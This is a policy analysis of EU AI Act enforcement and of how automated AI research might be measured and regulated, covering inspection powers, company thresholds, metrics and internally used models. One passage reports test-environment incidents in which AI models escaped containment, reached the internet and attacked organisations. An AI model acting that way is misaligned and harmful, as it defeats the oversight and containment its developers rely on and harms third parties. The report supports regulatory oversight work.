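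The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could collect the test questions and train its next model on them. But people also use logs to find out what went wrong when an agent misbehaves during a test, and two of the incidents the Commission is now asking about began in test environments. It would be safer for the Commission to keep a complete log of its own.

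If the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to weigh their ties to the AI industry, including shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider earlier evaluations they did for the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. METR did a commissioned review of Anthropic's research in November 2026, so it would probably have to account for that work if the Commission considered appointing it within the following year. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of those depend on the companies for access, so a strict approach could exclude most of the qualified evaluators. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, without a call for applicants.

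A provider may object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify.

In urgent cases the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the provider appears, at first sight, to have broken the Act. The Commission therefore can't use interim measures to keep a model off the market just because it hasn't yet decided the model's status.

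These powers have a gap when applied to AI research automation. The regulation on evaluations covers the model and the infrastructure that hosts it, but doesn't mention code repositories, records of experiments or interviews with staff, where most of the evidence about who does the research would be. Article 91 is broader and could probably reach written records if they bear on compliance. The regulation also lets the Commission define how a provider shares information in near real time. That might allow the Commission to receive continuous statistics on how a company uses AI agents in its research, although the drafters may well have intended something else.

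### Using the powers to decide a model's status

Articles 91 and 92 are mostly about compliance, and a provider can't breach a duty that doesn't apply to it. This makes it difficult for the Commission to use them to decide whether a model should have systemic-risk status. Whether it can do so depends on the kind of model. This is the report's own reading of the two articles.

| Model | Information under Article 91 | Evaluation under Article 92 |
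|---|---|---|
| Already has systemic-risk status | Yes | Yes, for either purpose |
| Above the compute threshold, but the provider hasn't notified the Commission | Yes | Yes, if the information isn't sufficient |
| Below the threshold, but perhaps as capable as the best models | Yes | Probably |
| Below the threshold, and notable only for its reach | Partly | Only to check the lower-tier duties |

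In the second case, the Commission is checking compliance when it asks how much compute the provider used, because failing to notify is a breach.

In the third case, the Commission can argue that a model with high-impact capabilities has the status automatically and that its provider already has the duties in Article 55. To check compliance, the Commission first has to know whether those duties apply, and it may need to test the model to find out. Article 51 supports this because it requires capabilities to be "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies", in the wording on the European Commission's page. Recital 113, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also supports it, since the AI Office is expected to find such models through its own monitoring as well as through alerts.

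A provider could answer that the second ground in Article 92 mentions only models "with systemic risk", and that lawmakers would have worded it differently if they had wanted the Commission to test models to classify them. It could also ask the EU courts to annul an evaluation decision as a misuse of powers, arguing that the Commission used a power for a purpose other than the one the law gave it for. Such claims rarely succeed. The Commission's reading seems better, since the alternative would let a provider avoid scrutiny by denying that the duties apply.

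The fourth case, a model that is popular but not especially capable, is harder. Its provider has no systemic-risk duties until the Commission designates the model. The documentation that the Act generally requires from providers covers training compute, the number of parameters and the training data, but not the number of users, which the Commission would most want to know. Providers of open-source models below the upper tier don't have to keep this documentation.

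The Commission has two ways around this. Article 53(3) obliges every provider to cooperate with the Commission in exercising its powers, which include designation. The scientific panel's tasks also include advising on classification, and the Commission can request information on the panel's behalf. Neither route clearly allows the Commission to demand the weights. It can always test a publicly available model, but only with the access an ordinary customer has.

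The Digital Markets Act avoids the problem by letting the Commission open an investigation to decide whether to designate a company. A law on AI research automation would need a similar power. Without it, the public body could investigate only companies already known to have crossed the threshold, and those would mostly be companies that had admitted it.

### The record from August 2025 to December 2026

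During the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office relied on compliance dialogues. In March 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training content, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The larger companies are also the most likely to have models with systemic risk, so the dialogues probably yielded the least information from the providers the AI Office most needed to hear from.

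The AI Office also had trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office's job postings offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. At that time the Office had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser post closed in December 2024.

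It filled the post 19 months later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI-enabled systems. His job includes supporting model testing and evaluation. The Office also opened a tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Employees would be a very good source on how much of a company's research AI does, since nobody else outside management sees the work day to day.

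The 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described would be stretched further if it also had to answer correspondence from the companies' lawyers.

The enforcement powers took effect soon after a serious incident. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw in other software to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

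The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to do so. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen didn't say which companies received them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The AI Office must therefore have had a working list of those providers, whether or not it publishes one.

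The letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term that seems to come from EU competition law. Under that law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction, so providers would be unwise to assume from the title that they may decline.

By September the Commission's tone had hardened. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who wanted providers "to get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

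The Commission sent more pointed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. On 12 October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) carried a news-agency report that the Commission was demanding answers about the risks of their models. Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as the first test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of the Euronews article, the AI Office acted because the documents the companies had volunteered were, in its view, insufficient. Uuk reported that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

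These questions go further than the August ones because they ask companies to account for what their models did. That is much closer to what an inquiry into AI research would need than a request for standard documents.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the disagreement is about the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists evaluation before release among the Commission's new powers, but that power is of little use for a model that the exemption protects.

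The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic and is assessing their replies. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission would argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

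### Evaluators inside the companies

The AI Office has organised a workshop on embedded evaluations, a closer form of inspection in which evaluators work inside the company for a time, with access similar to that of its staff. The European Commission's sign-up form, *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models*, asks applicants about their experience of risk evaluations. The Commission can already demand employee-level access to a model for a particular evaluation, so a short embedded test of a released model may not need a new law.

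Hungary wants to go much further. In October it circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that the team could join companies' work during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop development of models it considers dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, argued for the idea at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just made similar suggestions about outside experts, but he thought companies' voluntary promises weren't enough.

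The Commission has no general power to stop a company from developing a model, so this part of the plan would probably need new legislation. Even without that power, a team that spends three months in a laboratory could see who proposes the experiments, who writes the code and how often a person overrules the AI. A finding about research automation would depend on these facts, which tests of a finished model's abilities don't show.

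Inspectors who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see things as the company does. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors stationed at power plants but moves each one after a fixed number of years. An EU team could do the same, though it would need far more than 36 people.

### Designations, alerts and the missing list

As of early December 2026, no designation under Article 52(4) has become public. The European Commission's announcement at the start of enforcement covers the duties, the panel and the new reporting tools, but mentions no designated model. One legal research website describes a May 2026 decision that named three models. No Commission document has surfaced to support this, so it shouldn't count as part of the record.

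In August, the Commission designated ChatGPT, together with Reddit and Roblox, under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). That decision concerns an online service and does not give any of OpenAI's models systemic-risk status under the AI Act.

No qualified alert is publicly known either, but this is less significant. The scientific panel has existed only since June, and a majority of its members could have sent an alert without anyone outside the AI Office hearing about it.

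The European Commission doesn't seem to have published a list of models with systemic risk yet. This is hard to excuse, because Article 52 requires it to publish one even if it hasn't designated any models. Trade secrets could justify leaving out an unannounced model, but hardly one that millions of people use. Cornelißen notes that in September the Commission even declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

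The part of the mechanism that relies on companies' own calculations seems to work. Providers calculate their compute, those above the threshold notify the Commission, and the AI Office knows which providers to ask harder questions. It also used its power to demand information quickly. But there is no public sign that it has compelled access to a model for an evaluation, and no known case in which it decided a model's status against the provider's wishes.

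The Commission made its first designations sooner under two other laws. It designated the first very large platforms five months after the Digital Services Act entered into force, and the first gatekeepers four months after the Digital Markets Act began to apply. The AI Act's model rules have applied for 16 months, and the Commission has not yet designated a model. That may well be because every model that worries it is already above the threshold. The comparison is also a little unfair, because a company has no status under the other two laws until the Commission designates it, whereas most AI models with systemic risk receive their status automatically.

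That would be a good result for the AI Act, but we can learn very little from it about certifying AI research automation. No provider is known to have forced the Commission to show that a model meets the criteria, so nobody knows how long that would take or what evidence would persuade a court. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would do little to change this, because they would concern the companies' duties and not the status of their models. They could still show whether the Commission can find out what happened inside a laboratory against the company's wishes.

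## What an AI research automation threshold would measure

Companies use the phrase "automated AI research" for three different conditions, and a measure that suits one of them can be useless for another.

### Assistance, acceleration and replacement

AI assists researchers when they still do the research but hand parts of it to AI, such as writing code. It accelerates research when it speeds up a company's progress by some stated factor. It replaces researchers when it does the work without them.

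A company can reach one of these conditions and be far from the others. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, helps to show why. Let p be the share of research time spent on work that AI takes over, and s the factor by which AI does that work faster than people did. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people, the overall speedup S is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if AI did its share instantly, S would be only 5, because the other 20% would take people as long as before.

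A company's research would go twice as fast if AI instantly did half the work, or if people did every task in half the usual time with AI's help. Both cases would meet a threshold of doubled speed, although AI does nothing alone in the second. A company could also replace all its researchers with AI of equal skill and progress no faster, if its experiments mostly wait for available chips.

The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, but in real research the list changes. People run more experiments when experiments become easier to set up. The formula is still useful for showing that the share of work automated is not the same as the speed-up.

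Faster AI research is a concern mainly because safeguards and laws may not keep up. Replacing human researchers is a concern even if the work proceeds at the old pace, because people may no longer understand or check it.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's February 2026 wording described two years of progress in one. Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the pace of progress in capabilities. It clarified the wording in April and revised it again in July.

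Under the July version of the policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if progress accelerates dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- It observes or expects twice the rate of progress that it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate that it saw over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
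- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means making two such years' progress in one, an 81-fold scaleup, because the gains multiply (9 × 9). Doubling the researchers' productivity might achieve much less.

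Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if progress stays on its old trend, even if it would have been far slower without AI. For example, an index of capabilities might always have risen by 10 points a year, but ordinary methods are running out and would now add only 4 points, while AI adds the other 6. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, but this is not a crossing, since the trend might simply continue. The rule is reasonable if the worry is runaway speed. It is less so if the worry is that people are losing control of the research, because a company that owes most of its progress to AI has already changed a great deal.

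The new wording also changes how METR's November estimate for Anthropic compares with the threshold. AI now need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration, so there is no need to subtract the fifth that METR did not credit to AI. Anthropic could still reply that METR's earlier years don't include its fastest period.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. The lower level, High, measures assistance. A model reaches it if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. A model can reach the upper level, Critical, by replacing researchers or by accelerating research. Acceleration counts if OpenAI makes a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several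 months.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also separates acceleration from replacement. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the first level if its use results in AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates." It reaches the second if it can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Version 3.1, from April 2026, kept critical levels for machine-learning research and grouped them with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

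| Company | Assistance | Acceleration | Replacement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | Twice the rate of progress | All research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | A mid-career engineer's help for every researcher | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
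| Google DeepMind | No threshold | Substantially faster than historical rates | Any team improving AI, at comparable cost | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI set very different thresholds for AI research automation. A company that doubled its pace through automation could meet Anthropic's threshold, would probably meet Google DeepMind's, and would be well short of OpenAI's Critical level. A public body would have to choose among them or write its own.

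### Who decides, and how they treat doubt

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a model has crossed the automation threshold. They then share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. Anthropic must get an outside review if its risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and it has removed important information from the public version. If they wrongly decided that a model had not crossed, Anthropic would therefore not have to get a review unless the Trust asked for one. As of August 2026, the Trust had not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

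OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. At Google DeepMind, internal councils have been responsible for approving the response when a model reaches a warning level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found that the new governance section was thin and that the company still relied on its internal judgement.

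*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* mainly objects that OpenAI's Critical threshold comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before it is reached. The essay also complains that OpenAI has defined neither "generational improvement" nor "several months". The three-year figure depends on what "several months" means. At five times the pace, seven months would produce 35 months' worth of progress, while three months would produce 15. Self-improvement was also the only tracked category for which OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluators.

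The companies also treat doubt differently depending on the danger. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found it hard to say whether the model could significantly help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the protections as if the model could.

Anthropic assumed the worst about weapons misuse when it was in doubt, but it has not done so for automated research. In its August risk report, Anthropic found the doubling threshold unmet but added "we are less confident in this assessment", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Assuming the worst about weapons misuse required little of Anthropic because the protections were already in place. The automation threshold calls for much more, and a public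 body would have to say in advance how much doubt is enough to count as a crossing.

### What the EU code of practice covers

The safety and security chapter of the code of practice mentions AI research automation twice. Appendix 1.3.1 includes "capabilities to automate AI research and development" in its list of model capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk. Appendix 1.4 describes the four risks every signatory must assess, and its entry on loss of control mentions AI that autonomously creates or improves AI models.

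The first entry doesn't specify how capable a model must be at automating AI research, so it covers both a model that can tidy up a training script and one that can run a laboratory. The second entry comes closer to describing a model that replaces human researchers, because it requires autonomy. Neither mentions the pace of progress, so a company that had doubled its speed while its staff took part in every task would have to decide for itself what the code required.

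In May 2026 OpenAI, a signatory of the EU code, published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how its practices match the code and a Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of OpenAI's approach, but has risk tiers only for the code's four required risks. It has no tier for AI self-improvement, which the Preparedness Framework tracks as its own category, so anything about self-improvement has to come under loss of control.

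### Testing what a model can do

The most obvious measure is a benchmark of research tasks, such as RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024. METR compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended machine-learning tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. AI has improved a lot since then, but the results still show that whether AI outperforms researchers can depend on how much time they have.

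Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once scores reach the ceiling, as they had on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research by February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. METR (2026) had found in its original review that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's case. In August Anthropic reported that its clearest evaluations no longer registered gains.

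METR's time horizon avoids part of the problem by measuring task length. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because few tasks in the set were long enough to challenge the model. Stronger models released since then make this difficulty worse.

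The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes using the time horizon as a legal-style trigger, with development halting when an independent body measures a time horizon of more than two months. Two months is about 333 working hours, which is 23 times the estimate for Opus 4.6, or four and a half doublings. If the time horizon doubled every four months, a model would reach the limit in August 2027. The date would be September 2026 starting from the upper end of the estimate's interval, and January 2028 starting from the lower end.

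A regulator could anticipate that AI models will reach the threshold, as it can with compute, but could misjudge the date by more than a year. Longer tasks would reduce this uncertainty, but paying experts to spend two months on each of several dozen tasks is expensive.

Even a precise time horizon would establish only what a model can do. A company might use a very capable model cautiously. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues more generally that benchmarks may not reflect how much companies automate or whether oversight can keep up.

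### Measuring how much work AI does

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that people still steered or contributed to about 88% of its code changes, even though AI wrote most of its production code (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; covered by Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). The two findings are compatible because an engineer can steer a change by typing one sentence while an agent writes 400 lines of code.

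The remaining 12% is a less direct measure of work without people than it looks, because it depends heavily on definitions. For example, an engineer's one-click approval of an agent's plan counts as steering only under a strict definition. A corrected spelling mistake also counts as much as a new training method. The share is easy to manipulate too. Suppose people have a hand in 88 changes and agents make 12 alone. If the agents split each of theirs into five smaller changes, they account for 60 of 148, or 41%, although no more work has been automated.

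Lines of code are a worse measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, which the company says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In August it estimated that its research was going less than twice as fast. Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be right. If coding took half of the research time and became eight times as fast, research overall would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

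*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes several other metrics, including how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than people. If AI replaces staff, the capital share should rise, but it can also rise without any automation. A company that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on research staff has a capital share of 80%, and buying another $10 billion worth of chips would raise it to 90%. The capital share would therefore need to be read alongside other metrics, although it has the advantage that accountants already know how to check spending.

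Researchers are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, even though they know the work best and are easy to ask. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced software developers real tasks from their own projects and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. AI tools are much better now, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but it would be unwise to base a legal finding on the same kind of self-assessment.

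One difficulty applies to all these measures, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* raises it: somebody has to decide which value is too high. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on their internal use of AI. OpenAI's include the speed of its experiments and how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Neither company has said at what value it would limit anything.

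### Measuring the pace of progress

The other approach is to measure how fast models improve, regardless of who does the work. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, measured on its own code. A lower loss means better prediction. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as compute grows, would have suggested a slowdown.

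Seven is more than the five in OpenAI's Critical level, and early 2026 to November is several months. That doesn't mean OpenAI has crossed the threshold, which refers to whole generations of models and uses 2024 as the baseline. Kaplan's figures for Claude and for OpenAI's own models also showed that capabilities can rise a lot while pretraining loss hardly changes, and loss may also fall a lot while capabilities hardly change. Testing on code adds a further complication. If the test set includes recent code, AI probably wrote much of it, and a model may be better at predicting text written by a similar model.

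The record also doesn't show what caused the acceleration. More chips, better data and a few good human ideas would all lower the loss. To attribute a speed-up to AI, an assessor has to estimate what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. METR's 80% figure for Anthropic is such an estimate. It may be a good one, but a company facing costly duties could commission another expert who arrives at 40%.

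Google DeepMind's record is the hardest to interpret. In October it reported that its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, described recursive self-improvement in an interview on 29 November as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. The newspaper also linked recursive self-improvement to the faster release schedule.

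Part of the conflict is probably about words. The newspaper describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is consistent with people being involved in 88% of code changes. AI could also be a major factor while the overall pace stays the same, if progress would otherwise have slowed, as in the example of the index that always rises by 10 points. Or the situation may have changed within weeks.

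The October report is better evidence than the interview because it contains figures and explains its one outlier. A company has every reason to sound impressive in an interview about a run of successful releases. Still, both statements come from the same company in the same quarter, and a certifier who had only these two could not tell whether AI had accelerated Google DeepMind's research.

### How the measures compare with compute

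Compute is useful in law because an assessor can count it, a provider knows it in advance, it is hard to dispute, outsiders have some way to check it, and it belongs to one model. The table scores the candidate measures on these five properties. The scores are this report's own judgements, since no published source rates the measures this way.

| Measure | Countable | Known in advance | Hard to dispute | Visible to outsiders | Property of one model |
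|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Benchmarks of research tasks | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, after release | Yes |
| Length of tasks done unaided | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, after release | Yes |
| Share of code changes without a person | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Researchers' time and opinions | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Capital share of research spending | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
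| Pace of progress | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |

Outsiders can only estimate training compute, but a large training run needs a known number of chips and a lot of electricity, so a false compute figure has to be consistent with physical facts that other people can check.

Research automation has no such outside check. The public sees what the company chooses to publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's 186-page August document, thezvi noted how much of it the company didn't have to disclose. Anthropic could stop these voluntary disclosures next year.

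As part of its plans for the automation threshold, Anthropic has promised to keep central logs of all critical AI development and to have AI search them for problems. An assessor with access to logs like these could count tasks, interventions and approvals under their own definition instead of accepting the company's percentage. The result would also be much harder to dispute.

The last column is a problem even with full access, because a company may use several models in its research. If the share of changes made without people rose from 12% to 30% in a month when the company introduced a new model and gave all its agents better tools, nobody could say how much of the rise was due to the new model.

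Anthropic concluded that the automation threat does not apply to Mythos 5.1. Its first reason, that it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress attributable to AI, concerns the company over several model generations. Only its second reason, that the model isn't close to substituting for Anthropic's researchers, concerns the model itself.

Benchmark scores and task lengths do belong to a single model, and anyone can measure them on a model that is on the market. They do well in the last two columns because they test ability under set conditions, away from the company's actual research, which is also why they can't show how much of that research AI is doing.

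## Models used only inside the company that built them

AI companies usually start using a new model themselves before they sell it, and they may never sell it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The commentary also cites METR's estimate that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average in early 2026.

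A company that automates its research will probably do so with its best internal model. But the AI Act's rules on models depend on whether a model is supplied to the EU market, so the AI Office may have no power over that internal model and may not know it exists.

### What counts as placing on the market

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the market in the EU. Article 3(9) defines this as first making a model available there. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, so a free chatbot that people in France can use counts. The Act doesn't seem to cover a model that only a company's staff in California can use.

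The rules for AI systems also apply when a provider puts a system into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Lawmakers didn't add this for models. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a law-firm briefing, accordingly treats placing a model on the market as the condition for the Act to apply to its provider. On the narrow reading of the Act, a company has no duties for a model it never releases in the EU, while on the wide reading its own use of the model can be enough to create them.

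Some models are available only to selected partners. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Giving one commercial partner in the EU access should be enough to place a model on the EU market, because the definition of placing on the market has no minimum number of users. If all the partners are in the United States, the model isn't on the EU market, however capable it is.

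### The research exemptions

Three provisions exempt research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, so they can't have systemic-risk status. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

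Pistillo argues that the exemption in Article 2(8) covers research that people do on a model, such as training and testing it, but not research that the model does itself, such as writing the training code for its successor. On this reading, the exemption also ends when the company starts using the model, which includes putting it to work on its successor.

Article 3(63) is harder to reconcile with Pistillo's argument, because it excludes models "used for research", and a model that writes code for its successor fits that description. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used solely for research, development and prototyping. On that wording, a company whose staff also used its model for legal questions would lose the exclusion, while a company that used its model only for research could keep it. This would be a strange result, since the second company is more focused on automating AI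 research.

The scientific exemption in Article 2(6) looks narrow, because recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research as work to develop a product or improve its production.

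By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific. Finding a better training method for the next commercial model would be product-oriented, as would most of what people mean by AI research automation. The analogy isn't perfect. As Pistillo acknowledges, the Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and a general finding about AI can end up in a product.

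### Duties that begin before release

Other parts of the Act make little sense unless the AI Office has a role before a model goes on sale. A provider has to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which is usually before training. Providers also have to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission counts as starting with the large pre-training run.

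Under Measure 4.2 of the code of practice, signatories go ahead with developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The code's glossary defines use to include the signatory's own use, so a company can't meet this commitment by considering only how its customers use the model.

People who favour the narrow reading can accept all of this for models that a company means to sell in the EU. Pistillo likewise warns against confusing duties before release with the question of whether the Act covers models that a company only uses internally. A company that trains a model with 5×10^25 FLOP in January and plans to sell it in the EU in September has to notify the Commission before training. If the company is a signatory, it must also consider the risks of its own staff using the model before September. On the narrow reading, it has to do neither if it plans never to sell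 the model.

The company's duties would then depend on its plans, which the AI Office can't see and which can change. The company could honestly intend in January to keep the model for itself, then decide in June to sell it. The notice would presumably be due in June, after five months of internal use that nobody outside the company knew about.

Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Strictly speaking, a company that gives notice before training is therefore not yet the model's provider, and it never becomes one if it abandons the model. Lawmakers evidently wanted early notice anyway, which is a reason not to take the definitions too literally.

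A company might also keep a large model for itself and sell a small one trained on the large model's answers. The compute used to train the large model doesn't count towards the small model's total, and the large model isn't on the market, so the company may not have to notify the Commission of either.

The Commission's guidelines contain a possible answer, though the argument here is this report's own. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and they treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. If the small model is a continuation of the large one, selling the small one also places the large one on the market. However, the Commission's rules for counting compute treat the two as separate models, and the Commission would have trouble defending both positions in court.

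### Recital 97

*Recital 97* (in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu) exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties because of the harm they could do. The exemption therefore seems intended for ordinary models, such as one that sorts a company's invoices, and not for a frontier model that runs the company's research.

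Recital 97's exemption for purely internal processes might not cover research. A company's current chatbot would keep working if its research agents stopped, so in that sense the agents aren't essential to the product, but the company would soon have nothing competitive to sell. Pistillo notes that the European Commission's guidelines give use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. That example must cover at least the processes that recital 97 doesn't exempt.

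A recital can help explain an article but can't override it, so the wide reading can't rest on the recital alone. A supporter of the narrow reading could also argue that a model excluded by Article 3(63) isn't a general-purpose model, and so can't be one with systemic risk.

### Can the AI Office reach an unreleased model?

Pistillo's main argument for the wide reading has four steps:

1. A model needs tools to do research, such as access to code and chips. A model combined with such tools is an AI system. The European Commission takes a similar view of AI agents, which it says typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems.
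2. A company that gives the system to its own staff in the EU puts it into service, because Article 3(11) covers own use.
3. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market.
4. The duties for models therefore apply, unless the scientific exemption does.

Apollo Research also finds the narrow reading unpersuasive, arguing that frontier companies generally build their internal models into systems. Pistillo adds that the narrow reading could have the odd result that the Act covers a company's weaker internal systems but not its strongest ones.

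The argument is weakest at the second step, which requires the staff to be in the EU. Many companies could keep their research agents away from their European offices without much inconvenience. Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to systems outside the EU if people use their output inside it, and Pistillo gives the example of research results sent to staff in Europe. But that article concerns systems, and the third step requires a system that someone has put into service, which by definition happens in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) might therefore bring the research system under the Act without imposing the duties for the model.

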